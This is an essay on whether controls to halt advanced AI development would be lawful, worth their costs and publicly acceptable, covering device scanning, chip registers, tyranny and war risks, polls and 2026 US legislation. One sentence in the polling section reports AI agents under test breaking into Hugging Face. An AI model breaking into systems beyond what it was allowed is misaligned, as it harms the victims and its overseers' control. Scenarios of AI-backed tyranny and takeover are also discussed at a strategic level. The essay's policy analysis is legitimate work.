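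A compulsory scanner on home computers would be easiest to defend legally if it reported only forbidden training. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005) that a drug dog sniffing a car during a lawful traffic stop isn't a search, since the sniff reveals only contraband. But in *Florida v. Jardines* (2013) it held that bringing a drug dog to the front door of a house is a search, because police had entered private property to do it. A compulsory program on a home computer seems closer to *Jardines*. It would also be less precise than a drug dog is supposed to be, because it could mistake harmless work for forbidden training.

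American courts might allow more in an emergency. In *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down roadblocks for finding drugs, but said police could almost certainly set up a suitably tailored roadblock to stop an imminent terrorist attack. By that reasoning, a brief scan for one stolen model that was about to cause a disaster might be lawful. Permanent scanning in case somebody trains a dangerous model would be much harder to justify.

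In Europe, the closest ruling is *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024). Russia had ordered Telegram to help the authorities decrypt users' messages. The European Court of Human Rights found this disproportionate, because weakening the encryption for a few suspects would weaken it for everyone. A scanner inside every device could do similar damage to security. The EU's Court of Justice had already gone further in *Schrems* (2015), holding that general access to the content of people's communications violates the essence of the right to privacy, so a good purpose can't justify it.

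The European Convention on Human Rights lets governments suspend some rights, including privacy, in a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but only with measures that are strictly necessary. In a 2009 case about Britain's detention of terrorism suspects after 2001, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that such an emergency could last for years, but ruled against the detentions because they applied only to foreigners. A government that wanted to scan every device would have to show that nothing narrower would work, which would be difficult while training a dangerous AI required a large data centre.

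## Could the controls do more harm than the danger they prevent?

Controls that courts would uphold could still leave people worse off than if governments had done nothing. They might help someone establish a lasting tyranny, and enforcing them might start a war. They would also delay any benefits from better AI.

### Tyranny

The first danger is totalitarianism, which the economist Bryan Caplan examines in *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter in a 2008 book on global catastrophic risks. He is particularly worried that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the justification for a world government, which could then turn totalitarian. He writes that brutal governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, and that they needed only a small fraction of that brutality to stay in power. In a 2008 post on Econlib, he gives a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world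 government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more.

Past regimes of this kind softened or fell fairly quickly. Caplan noted on Econlib (2005) that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume relatively normal lives after Mao died. A world government would also have to survive the death of its founder, but its subjects would have no freer country to flee to or compare with their own.

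Caplan says the 5 per cent is a guess, and he has never lost sleep over the scenario. Spread evenly over the thousand years, it gives about a 0.15 per cent chance that such a government will emerge in any thirty-year period. His argument also applies much better to grand remedies than to modest ones. One reader replied that asteroid watchers were asking only for a few tens of millions of dollars' worth of telescopes and computers, which nobody could use to rule the world.

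Recent work on AI adds to the worry by explaining how a tyranny could do without willing helpers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) notes that soldiers and police can restrain a government by refusing particular orders, or by overthrowing it or standing aside while others do. AI that took over their work would weaken both restraints, and might also predict protests and stop them before they put pressure on the government. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a hypothetical dictator whose army and police are completely loyal drones and robots. Foreign enemies, employees of the company that built the machines, or politicians already in office might seize control of such a force. In a scenario from *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), the plotters are a company executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted access to an unreleased model.

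Critics and supporters of strong controls can both cite this work. A ruler with a robot police force would find the High-tech Panopticon very useful for identifying whom to arrest. But all of these scenarios depend on highly capable AI, which a halt is meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse parts of their draft, such as concentrating chips in monitored sites and tracking researchers. They answer that the present course is much more dangerous, because a private company would probably build the first superintelligence and perhaps one to ten people would control it.

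This is a good answer for superintelligence, but it is less convincing for existing AI, which governments can use for surveillance and which would keep running during a halt. A halt might also end up concentrating power. One condition that Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting the restrictions is a single, globally monitored AI project, and whoever directed that project would have no competitors.

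The risk of tyranny depends heavily on what information the authorities collect. A register of data-centre chips doesn't show who criticises the president or attends a protest, so a government would need other powers to use it for repression. The main danger from the register is that officials could deny computing power to a rival party's supporters or a hostile newspaper, which would be a serious abuse but far short of total control. MIRI's research restrictions are more dangerous in this respect, because they require a list of named people, their jobs and their answers in interviews.

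### War

A halt also needs a way to stop countries that refuse to join. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that great powers would use force for this even without a treaty. A state that expected a rival's superintelligence to end its independence would sabotage the project first, and fear of sabotage would discourage everyone from racing. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. MIRI thinks the world may end up in such a regime by default, and that it would be stable only if each side could see the other's projects well enough and sabotage them.

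In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the researcher Oscar Delaney breaks the argument into three steps, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American development by at least six months. He then gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance that all three steps hold is therefore about 25 per cent.

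The same figures imply a 17 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States doesn't back down. Many of those cases would stop short of war, since Delaney thinks hacking is far more likely than anything worse. But his list of possible attacks also includes assassinating researchers, firing missiles at data centres and exploding nuclear weapons high above the United States to destroy its electronics.

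Nuclear deterrence is an imperfect guide. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* explains that each side in the Cold War threatened to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM depends on preventive sabotage. A nuclear strike is also unmistakable, while an AI project grows gradually, and a leader could add chips slowly enough that no single step seemed worth a war. Delaney replies that vague limits can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly when NATO would shoot down one of its aircraft, but the risk makes it more careful.

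Deterrence also requires both sides to believe that superintelligence is possible and dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that somebody always remains unconvinced. A president who thought superintelligence was a fantasy would see an attack on American data centres as unprovoked. The paper adds that an unrestrained race also makes escalation more likely, so one has to compare the risk of war with and without the controls.

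Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* answers that seeking total dominance through superintelligence deserves that description, and that sabotage can be self-defence. That is reasonable if the rival is seeking dominance, but the attacker would be judging the rival's aims from incomplete intelligence. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* notes that great powers have sometimes started preventive wars when they feared that power was shifting to a rival.

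Planning for sabotage would also create an incentive to limit data centres' security. Delaney writes that supporters of MAIM might want data centres built far from cities, so that attacks would kill fewer people, and might not want them to have the strongest cybersecurity, so that a worried rival could use hackers instead of missiles. But weaker security would make it easier to steal a dangerous model's weights, and a halt has to prevent such theft.

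MIRI's draft allows force only as a last resort and includes rules meant to make its use more predictable. A member could use force if it had credible evidence that someone was building superintelligence or was about to start. It would have to publish a statement naming its targets and the conditions under which it would stop, and it could not annex territory or overthrow a government.

These rules would help, but they have two weaknesses. When the Executive Council reviewed an attack, the United States or China could veto a finding against itself. And only members would promise not to retaliate, so the promise would not bind a nuclear-armed country outside the agreement.

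Using force as a last resort would have precedent. Scher and colleagues cite cases where governments used it to back up arms control, including the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998, the Stuxnet worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. However, neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions. Threats of force are therefore most credible against weaker countries, while the two countries most likely to build superintelligence are among the hardest to coerce.

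*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the AI race or slow it. This strategy would not provoke other countries by threatening their data centres, but it would leave any government or company free to build a misaligned superintelligence.

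### Benefits people would give up

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and imposing costs on industry and financial markets. People would keep existing and specialised models but go without more capable general-purpose AI, such as a system that could run a whole medical research programme.

Nobody knows how much the benefits delayed by a halt to AI development would be worth, but an invented example shows the possible scale. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose better AI would prevent 5 per cent of those deaths, and a halt delayed it by 20 years. The delay would lead to 60 million deaths that AI would have prevented, about as many as in the Second World War. Suppose also that AI would raise the growth of the world economy from 3 to 4 per cent a year. After 20 years, the halt would leave the economy about 18 per cent smaller.

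Sixty million is 0.75 per cent of the world's 8 billion people. If we count only people alive today and leave out tyranny and war, this halt would have to reduce the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points to be worthwhile. Someone who expected AI to prevent half of all deaths would need a reduction of 7.5 points. The calculation also assumes that the halt ends. If governments never lifted it, the lost benefits would keep adding up, even after researchers had learned how to build the technology safely.

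Caplan would probably stress the economic growth lost to controls. He argues that countries that "did nothing" about poverty in the twentieth century often grew rich gradually, while those that waged "total war" on it often stifled growth, and in some cases people starved. But humanity could not recover from extinction the way poor countries could recover from bad policy, so his lesson is more useful for deciding how broad the controls should be than whether to have any.

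### Would the safeguards last?

Scher and colleagues suggest limiting abuse by narrowing what the authorities may do, requiring several countries to share control, and making the system transparent. Other common safeguards are expiry dates and outside audits. All would be easier to keep up for two years than for the decades a halt might last.

**Expiry dates** force legislators to reconsider whether a power is necessary, but they often keep it. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, the French parliament extended a state of emergency six times. The emergency ended in 2017, after parliament had written several of its powers into ordinary law. American presidents have renewed a national emergency over Iran every year since 1979. Expiry dates do sometimes end a power, as in 2020, when Congress did not renew the part of the Patriot Act that intelligence agencies had once used to collect Americans'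 phone records in bulk.

MIRI's draft has no expiry date, though members would meet every three years to review it. An expiry date would endanger the halt, because the halt could lapse at each renewal. It might be better to let powers over people, such as compulsory interviews, expire and to make the chip register permanent.

Dividing authority over the inspectors between the two leading countries would stop either from turning them against the other. It would protect their citizens less, because neither government has much reason to defend the other's dissidents. Citizens would have to rely on courts and legislatures at home, which can change a great deal in thirty years. If there were a 2 per cent chance each year of a government that wanted to use the system against its opponents, the chance of at least one in thirty years would be about 45 per cent.

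**Open audits** conflict with the secrecy that inspections require. To protect sensitive information, Scher and colleagues suggest adapting a rule that intelligence services use among themselves. The rule forbids passing on shared information without the supplying agency's permission, and it can apply even to oversight bodies. Auditors could then check how many chips the authorities had counted, but perhaps not the evidence behind an accusation or an air strike.

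The most durable safeguard is probably to collect very little. A later government can dismiss an auditor or change what a privacy-protecting inspection checks, but it can't search records that nobody made. A chip register can meet this standard fairly easily, unlike universal surveillance, which has to observe what everyone does.

### A comparison with invented numbers

A control is worth having if

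ΔC × L₁ > ΔT × L₂ + ΔW × L₃ + K

where ΔC is the fall in the risk of an AI catastrophe, ΔT and ΔW are the increases in the risks of tyranny and war, L₁, L₂ and L₃ are the losses if each of them happens, and K is the running cost, including benefits forgone. All the changes are relative to a world without the control.

Every number in this comparison is invented. Suppose an AI catastrophe does 100 units of harm, a lasting world tyranny 60 and a major war 20. The chip register includes inspections of large sites and is assumed to reduce the risk mainly by making a later halt possible. The third option adds universal surveillance to a halt.

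| Control | Share of AI risk removed | Added risk of tyranny | Added risk of war | Running cost and lost benefits | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | 20% | 0.1 points | 0.2 points | 0.1 units | 0.2 units |
| Enforced halt | 60% | 1 point | 3 points | 2 units | 3.2 units |
| Halt with universal surveillance | 70% | 10 points | 3 points | 3 units | 9.6 units |

If the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10 per cent, the enforced halt lowers it by 6 percentage points, a benefit of 6 units. The halt also does 3.2 units of harm, so the net benefit is 2.8 units. The next table shows the net benefit at other levels of risk.

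| Control | Net benefit if AI risk is 2% | If it is 10% | If it is 30% | Breaks even at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | +0.2 | +1.8 | +5.8 | 1% |
| Enforced halt | −2.0 | +2.8 | +14.8 | 5% |
| Halt with universal surveillance | −8.2 | −2.6 | +11.4 | 14% |

People who agree about how dangerous the controls are can still disagree about whether to have them, because they estimate the risk from AI differently. Someone who puts that risk at 2 per cent should support only the register. At 10 per cent the halt also becomes worthwhile, and at 30 per cent even universal surveillance is better than nothing. Experts' estimates span much of this range. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents at top AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. The other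 62 per cent gave a lower figure or none.

The break-even point also depends on the other assumptions. If better AI would bring such large benefits that a halt meant losing 10 units instead of 2, the halt would break even at a catastrophe risk of 19 per cent instead of 5. If Scher and colleagues are right that unrestricted development is more likely than a halt to end in tyranny, a halt would reduce the risk of tyranny instead of adding to it. If it lowered that risk by 2 percentage points, it would break even at a catastrophe risk of about 2 per cent.

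The case against the High-tech Panopticon has to rest on what governments might do with it rather than on its cost. In his 2008 post, Caplan used a standard value of $10 million per life to calculate the worth of removing a small risk to everyone. By that method, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth $800 trillion, or about seven years of world output. Even at a tenth of that value per life, it is worth $80 trillion, more than twice the roughly $34 trillion it would cost to run the Panopticon for thirty years.

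A control can be better than doing nothing but worse than a less invasive option. At a 30 per cent risk, the halt alone has a higher net benefit than the halt with universal surveillance. In this example, adding surveillance removes another tenth of the AI risk but does another 6.4 units of harm, so it is worthwhile only if the risk is above 64 per cent. That threshold depends on how well the halt works without surveillance. If small computers became able to train dangerous models, the halt alone might remove only 10 per cent of the risk. If adding surveillance still raised the total to 70 per cent, it would be worthwhile at a risk of about 11 per cent.

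## What would the public accept?

In a democracy, voters would have to tolerate a halt to AI development, probably through several elections. Most Americans say they want AI to develop more slowly. Far fewer choose to stop it when a poll also offers a milder option, and pollsters have barely asked about the inspections and research bans that a halt would require.

### American opinion in autumn 2026

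The Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, 8 per cent too slowly, and about a quarter at the right pace. The share who said it was too fast was 76 per cent among Democrats and 54 per cent among Republicans. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

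Quinnipiac University asked about policy more directly. It interviewed 1,202 adults on 24–27 September, according to Choi's *81% of Americans Say AI Safety Comes Before Innovation*, a Korean news article. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the four courses for American AI companies that respondents could choose between. Thirty per cent chose to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", and 47 per cent chose to slow down. Another 14 per cent preferred the current pace and 5 per cent a faster one, according to El Balad's *86% of Americans Support Independent Safety Standards for AI Companies*, an Egyptian report on the same poll. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) concludes from a mid-September poll that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

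These views are not new. In July 2023, 72 per cent of voters in a YouGov poll wanted to slow AI down and 8 per cent wanted to speed it up, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). Views also seem to have changed little during 2026, although Choi writes that public anxiety has increased because of incidents like the one in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face. In February, 63 per cent already thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and YouGov (2026) put the figure at 71 per cent in early May. The pollsters use different methods, so comparing their figures could miss a small shift, but probably not a large one.

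Among Republicans, however, the share who said AI was advancing too quickly may have fallen. It was 66 per cent in YouGov's poll at the end of May and 54 per cent in the AP-NORC poll in September. President Trump argued against slowing down between the two polls, and some of his supporters may have come to agree with him. But different firms ran the polls, so they are weak evidence of a shift.

### How the wording changes the answer

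Campaigners quote much higher support for a pause than Quinnipiac's 30 per cent. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a pause, surveyed Americans that year and found that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. The AI Safety Newsletter describes another poll, released alongside an open letter against superintelligence. About two in three adults in that poll said nobody should create superintelligence, at least until it is proven safe and controllable.

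In September 2026 the progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68 per cent supported the bill and 25 per cent opposed it. Even among Republicans, 63 per cent supported it.

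| What respondents could support | Poll | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, as one of four options | Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026 | 30% |
| Slowing down, as one of the same four options | Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026 | 47% |
| An immediate pause until safety is proven | Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Just under two-thirds |
| A temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | Data for Progress in Common Dreams, 2026 | 68% |
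| Independent safety standards, even if they slow development | Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026 | 86% |

The number of answer options, rather than bias among campaigners, can explain most of the gap between 30 and 68 per cent. If a question offers only "for" and "against", someone who would rather slow down has to decide whether a pause is better than carrying on as before. If everyone who chose "stop" in the Quinnipiac poll also supported the bill, about four-fifths of those who chose "slow down" would have to support it too for the total to reach 68 per cent. That seems plausible, so more than half of the support for the bill could come from people who would prefer something weaker.

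If nobody proposes a compromise, the 68 per cent figure is more relevant to a senator, who must vote yes or no on the bill. But Congress nearly always has a compromise available, and the Quinnipiac result suggests that many of the bill's supporters would be content with one.

The questions also don't specify how long a pause "until safe" would last. A company might be able to evaluate a model's safety within months, but proving that a superintelligence is safe could take decades, and MIRI's draft agreement allows for a halt of that length. People who say yes may be picturing a short interruption.

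### Would Americans stop if China did not?

Americans also want their country to stay competitive. El Balad reports that 69 per cent of people in the Quinnipiac poll said it was important for the United States to compete with China in AI. The AP-NORC figure was slightly under half, according to the Los Angeles Times, but it counted only people who called this "extremely" or "very" important. Quinnipiac's figure probably also includes people who answered "somewhat" important, since the university counted them when it reported on guardrails. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, based on a panel of 2,000 people, also finds strong support for American leadership.

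When polls make people choose between AI safety and speed, most people usually choose safety. In December 2025 Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between a careful approach that would manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that 8 in 10 chose the careful approach. The wording favored that approach because it didn't say that China might overtake the United States as a result. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that in a harder test in April 2026, a majority still preferred stricter rules at the risk of losing the American lead.

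"Stricter rules" are much less restrictive than a halt, though. A voter might accept safety tests that delay American companies by a few months, but still oppose halting their work while Chinese companies continue.

An agreement with China would avoid the problem, but voters are divided about international cooperation too. In May 2026, 51 per cent wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49 per cent wanted it to act independently, according to Fox News (2026). Six in ten Democrats preferred coordination and six in ten Republicans preferred independence. The question included nothing about China or what other countries would do in return, so some of the 49 per cent might accept a treaty that bound China equally.

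An experiment on climate treaties gives a better idea of how much reciprocity matters. In *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design* (2013), the political scientists Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve showed people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States pairs of imaginary agreements. They randomly varied the cost to households, the number of participating countries and the penalties for missing a target, to measure each feature's effect separately. People preferred agreements that cost less, included more countries and imposed a small sanction on countries that broke their promises.

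If opinion on AI works similarly, a halt that included China would be more popular than one by America alone, and modest penalties would increase support. The experiment is less useful for judging support for bombing data centres, the last resort in MIRI's draft. Participants were also told what they would pay each month, whereas polls on AI seldom mention what people would give up. People might answer rather differently if a question said "even if it slows down the search for cancer treatments" instead of "even if it slows down AI development".

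### Britain, the European Union and China

British voters seem to hold similar views to American ones. In January 2025 YouGov polled 2,344 British adults for Control AI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. Sixty per cent supported a ban on developing AI "smarter than humans", and 87 per cent supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems are safe before release. The gap suggests that some people who want strict safety rules don't support a ban, even when they aren't offered a "slow down" option instead.

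The European Commission's surveys have asked about more ordinary matters than a worldwide halt. In a Eurobarometer survey published in February 2025, 84 per cent of people across the EU said AI needed careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency at work. This shows broad support for regulation, but it is very little evidence of whether Europeans would support a halt.

Evidence from China is thinner still. A 2023 KPMG study, summarised by Axios, found that 86 per cent of people there were confident in their government's ability to regulate AI, compared with 49 per cent in the United States and 45 per cent in Britain. Chinese respondents may be reluctant to criticise the government, so the true gap could be smaller. This confidence suggests that the Chinese public would probably go along with whichever policy the leadership chose, not that it wants a halt. For a treaty, the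 leadership's view therefore matters much more than the public's.

### What pollsters have not asked

The questions in these polls are mostly about aims, such as more safety or a slower pace. People who support a pause haven't said whether they would accept foreign inspectors in American data centres, government power to stop a scientist from publishing, or government checks on what runs on their laptops. A 2024 poll, commissioned by an advocacy group and reported by TIME, came somewhat closer to the issue of enforcement. Half of voters wanted the United States to use its lead in AI to stop any country from building a very powerful system, but the question didn't mention the risk of war.

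Inspections of AI companies would probably be popular. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86 per cent of Americans support independent safety standards and 74 per cent have little or no trust in the companies' leaders. Foreign inspectors would probably be more controversial, because voters are fairly evenly divided on coordinating with other countries.

It is harder to predict whether the public would accept research bans. The Future of Life Institute reports that Americans, when asked who should decide how advanced AI develops, put international scientific organisations first, followed by national regulators and independent scientific bodies. People who trust scientists that much might accept a ban that leading scientists recommended. But they might also resent a law that stopped scientists from publishing, particularly if the government punished well-known researchers.

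For personal devices, older disputes about phones are more informative. In December 2015 two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and the FBI wanted Apple to unlock a phone that one of them had used. In a Pew survey in February 2016, 51 per cent of Americans said Apple should help and 38 per cent said it should not. Only about half the public sided with the FBI, even though the case involved one phone whose user was dead and had committed mass murder. Routine checks on the computers of people whom nobody suspects would presumably get less support, at least until someone had used such a computer to do something terrible.

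People also don't always do what they tell pollsters they would do with their phones. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Samuel Altmann and colleagues asked nearly 6,000 people in France, Germany, Italy, Britain and the United States about an app that would warn them if they had been near an infected person. About three-quarters said they would probably or definitely install it. When England and Wales introduced such an app later in 2020, about 28 per cent of the population used it regularly. Some people had no suitable phone, and the app differed from the one in the survey, but the gap is large enough to suggest that any poll on device monitoring may overstate what people would accept.

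### Trading liberty for security

Researchers have studied whether people would trade liberty for security in two real emergencies. For *Civil Liberties vs. Security* (2004), Darren Davis and Brian Silver surveyed 1,448 American adults by telephone between November 2001 and January 2002, soon after the September 11 attacks. In each question, respondents chose between a civil liberty and a security measure. About 45 per cent said it would be necessary to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism, while the rest wanted to preserve their freedoms even at some risk. Only about a third would let the government monitor phone calls and emails. More people were therefore willing to give up "some civil liberties" than to accept this particular intrusion, and the same may prove true of measures to prevent an AI catastrophe.

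Davis and Silver found that people who felt more threatened were less supportive of civil liberties, but that this depended on their trust in the federal government. People with little trust were unwilling to give up liberties even when they felt highly threatened. Black Americans were much less willing to give up liberties than white or Latino Americans, after allowing for other differences between the groups.

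This matters for AI because trust is low. Two-thirds of Americans doubt that government policy will ensure appropriate use of AI, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026). Davis and Silver measured a somewhat different kind of distrust. People who think the government will do too little about AI may want it to have more power, while people who think it will spy on its critics want it to have less. Pollsters would have to separate the two groups to find out how many people would reject surveillance however frightened they were.

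Marcella Alsan and colleagues studied the COVID-19 pandemic in *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (2023). They collected about 550,000 survey responses in 15 countries, including China and the United States, asking people which rights they would give up for better protection of public health. They used both experiments and differences that arose naturally during the pandemic to test whether worry about health made people more willing to give up rights.

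Worry made people more willing to sacrifice civil liberties. An increase of one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average person and someone more worried than five-sixths of the population, raised willingness by an estimated 68 to 83 per cent of the gap between the average American respondent and the average Chinese respondent, who was more willing. People with less income or education were less willing in every country, and so were those who had once lived under communist rule.

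The effect of a crisis fades, though. Pew and other pollsters have repeatedly asked Americans whether the average person needs to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism. About 29 per cent said yes in 1997, 55 per cent in September 2001 and 40 per cent in 2011. In an earlier version of their study, Alsan and colleagues found that willingness to give up civil liberties declined gradually during the pandemic before levelling off. Support for a long halt to AI could fade in the same way.

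These studies probably exaggerate what people would accept to prevent a danger they haven't experienced. By the time of the surveys, Americans had watched the twin towers collapse, and nearly everyone knew somebody at risk from the virus. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 73 per cent of Americans say they are concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but only 38 per cent are very concerned. Many Americans use AI every day without obvious harm. People could also see how staying at home protected their families, but it is hard to see how banning a mathematical paper would protect anyone.

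However, much of what a halt requires, such as a register of data-centre chips, would restrict most people less than a lockdown. The evidence from 2001 and 2020 is therefore most relevant to device monitoring and universal surveillance. It suggests that the public would accept these only after a disaster, if they trusted the authorities, and probably only with an end date.

### From support to votes

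Politicians care about public support mainly when it changes votes. On AI, salience (how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues) seems to lag well behind support. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) reports that 71 per cent of registered voters prefer candidates who support stricter guardrails for AI. But the question covers only AI, and real candidates also differ on taxes, abortion and immigration, so a Republican who wants guardrails won't necessarily vote for a Democrat to get them.

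Voters haven't clearly connected AI to either party. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 42 per cent thought Democrats would handle it better and 29 per cent thought Republicans would. Labow reports that the AP-NORC poll of adults found 23 per cent for the Democrats and 21 per cent for the Republicans. The results probably differ mainly because AP-NORC offered "neither" as an answer, which 39 per cent chose, while Quinnipiac counted "no difference" only when people volunteered it. If so many people choose neither party when offered that option, many of those who named a party to Quinnipiac probably had only a weak preference.

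Voters tend to worry more about economic disruption from AI than about loss of human control, according to research from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 52 per cent of Americans are more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent are more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. A government could address these concerns by helping displaced workers and tightening rules against misuse, without restricting the development of superintelligence.

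Data centres are the AI issue that has moved people to act. Seventy-two per cent of Americans now oppose one in their own community, up from 65 per cent in March, according to Choi. In WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026), Quinnipiac analyst Tim Malloy attributes the opposition to concerns about the environment, noise and energy use. Fifty-five per cent of Republicans and 85 per cent of Democrats are opposed.

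Supporters of a halt may struggle to build on this opposition to data centres, even though fewer data centres would mean less compute. A protest that moves a data centre to another county doesn't reduce compute, and people who object to the noise have no reason to care what the chips are calculating. The protests could even make a halt harder to enforce if they scattered computing across many smaller sites.

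The midterm elections on 3 November 2026 will be the first national test of whether AI changes votes. Exit polls may not settle the matter, because they usually ask voters to pick the most important issue from a short list, which may not include AI. If candidates who supported strict controls did better than others from their own party in similar districts, that would be stronger evidence. Even then, analysts would have to work out how much of the difference came from fear of superintelligence and how much from anger about electricity bills.

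## What have governments agreed to, and what holds them back?

Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections, starting on 3 January 2027. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wants her party to start with a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. No major government has adopted either. The table shows how far the United States, the European Union, China and Britain had gone by early December 2026.

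| Measure | The furthest that any of the four has gone |
|---|---|
| Company reporting | Law in the EU and some American states |
| Outside audits | EU regulators may test models; American companies have promised audits |
| Chip tracking | An American bill on exported chips, close to becoming law |
| Data-centre inspection | No routine checks on what AI chips are computing |
| Enforced pause | An American bill, still in committee |
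| Bans on research | The same bill, for work on superintelligence |
| Control of personal devices | Nothing aimed at preventing an AI catastrophe |
| Surveillance of everyone | Nothing aimed at preventing an AI catastrophe |

### American controls on chips

The American measures that have advanced furthest are meant to keep chips from China. The best AI chip Chinese companies could buy under licence in November was Nvidia's H200, a step below its top models. They could rent better chips in other countries, but on 16 November the Commerce Department moved to stop this. Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though companies based in the United States are exempt, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

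Three bills would go further, as The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) explains:

- The Chip Security Act, from Representatives Bill Huizenga (Republican) and Bill Foster (Democrat), targets smuggling by making companies verify where exported AI chips are.
- The AI Overwatch Act, from Senators Jim Banks (Republican) and Elizabeth Warren (Democrat), would give Congress more oversight of chip exports.
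- The Match Act, from Senator Pete Ricketts (Republican), would press American allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China.

Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that on 3 December the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed to add all three to the annual defence bill. They were not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The White House had not endorsed them, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that President Trump would have to sign almost anything in that bill because he wants the military spending.

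The Chip Security Act is the closest any of these governments has come to chip tracking. It passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee 42 to 0, and the Commerce Department would have 180 days to introduce the first requirements, according to Legis1. Companies could show where their chips are through inspections, signed statements or signals from the chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, quotes a clause saying that nothing in the bill requires a kill switch. The authorities would therefore learn where exported chips are but couldn't turn them off. They would learn nothing about chips that stay in the United States, which a register for enforcing a halt would also have to cover.

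A former congressman argues in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that export controls backfire. In 1998 he voted to restrict exports of commercial satellites, and foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts. He thinks the same thing is happening with AI chips, because Huawei shipped 572,000 in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. Those figures don't show how good the chips are, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. But if the former congressman is right, export controls would also make a later halt harder to verify, because more of the world's chips would come from factories that American law can't reach.

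### American rules for AI companies

The US federal government relies mostly on promises from AI developers. Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers AI in general, which Trump prefers to call "super intelligence". The Associated Press reported that it commits the companies to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce the accord in court.

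US states have gone further. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has also ordered officials to speed up a law on independent oversight of AI companies. States can make companies more open, but they can't negotiate with China.

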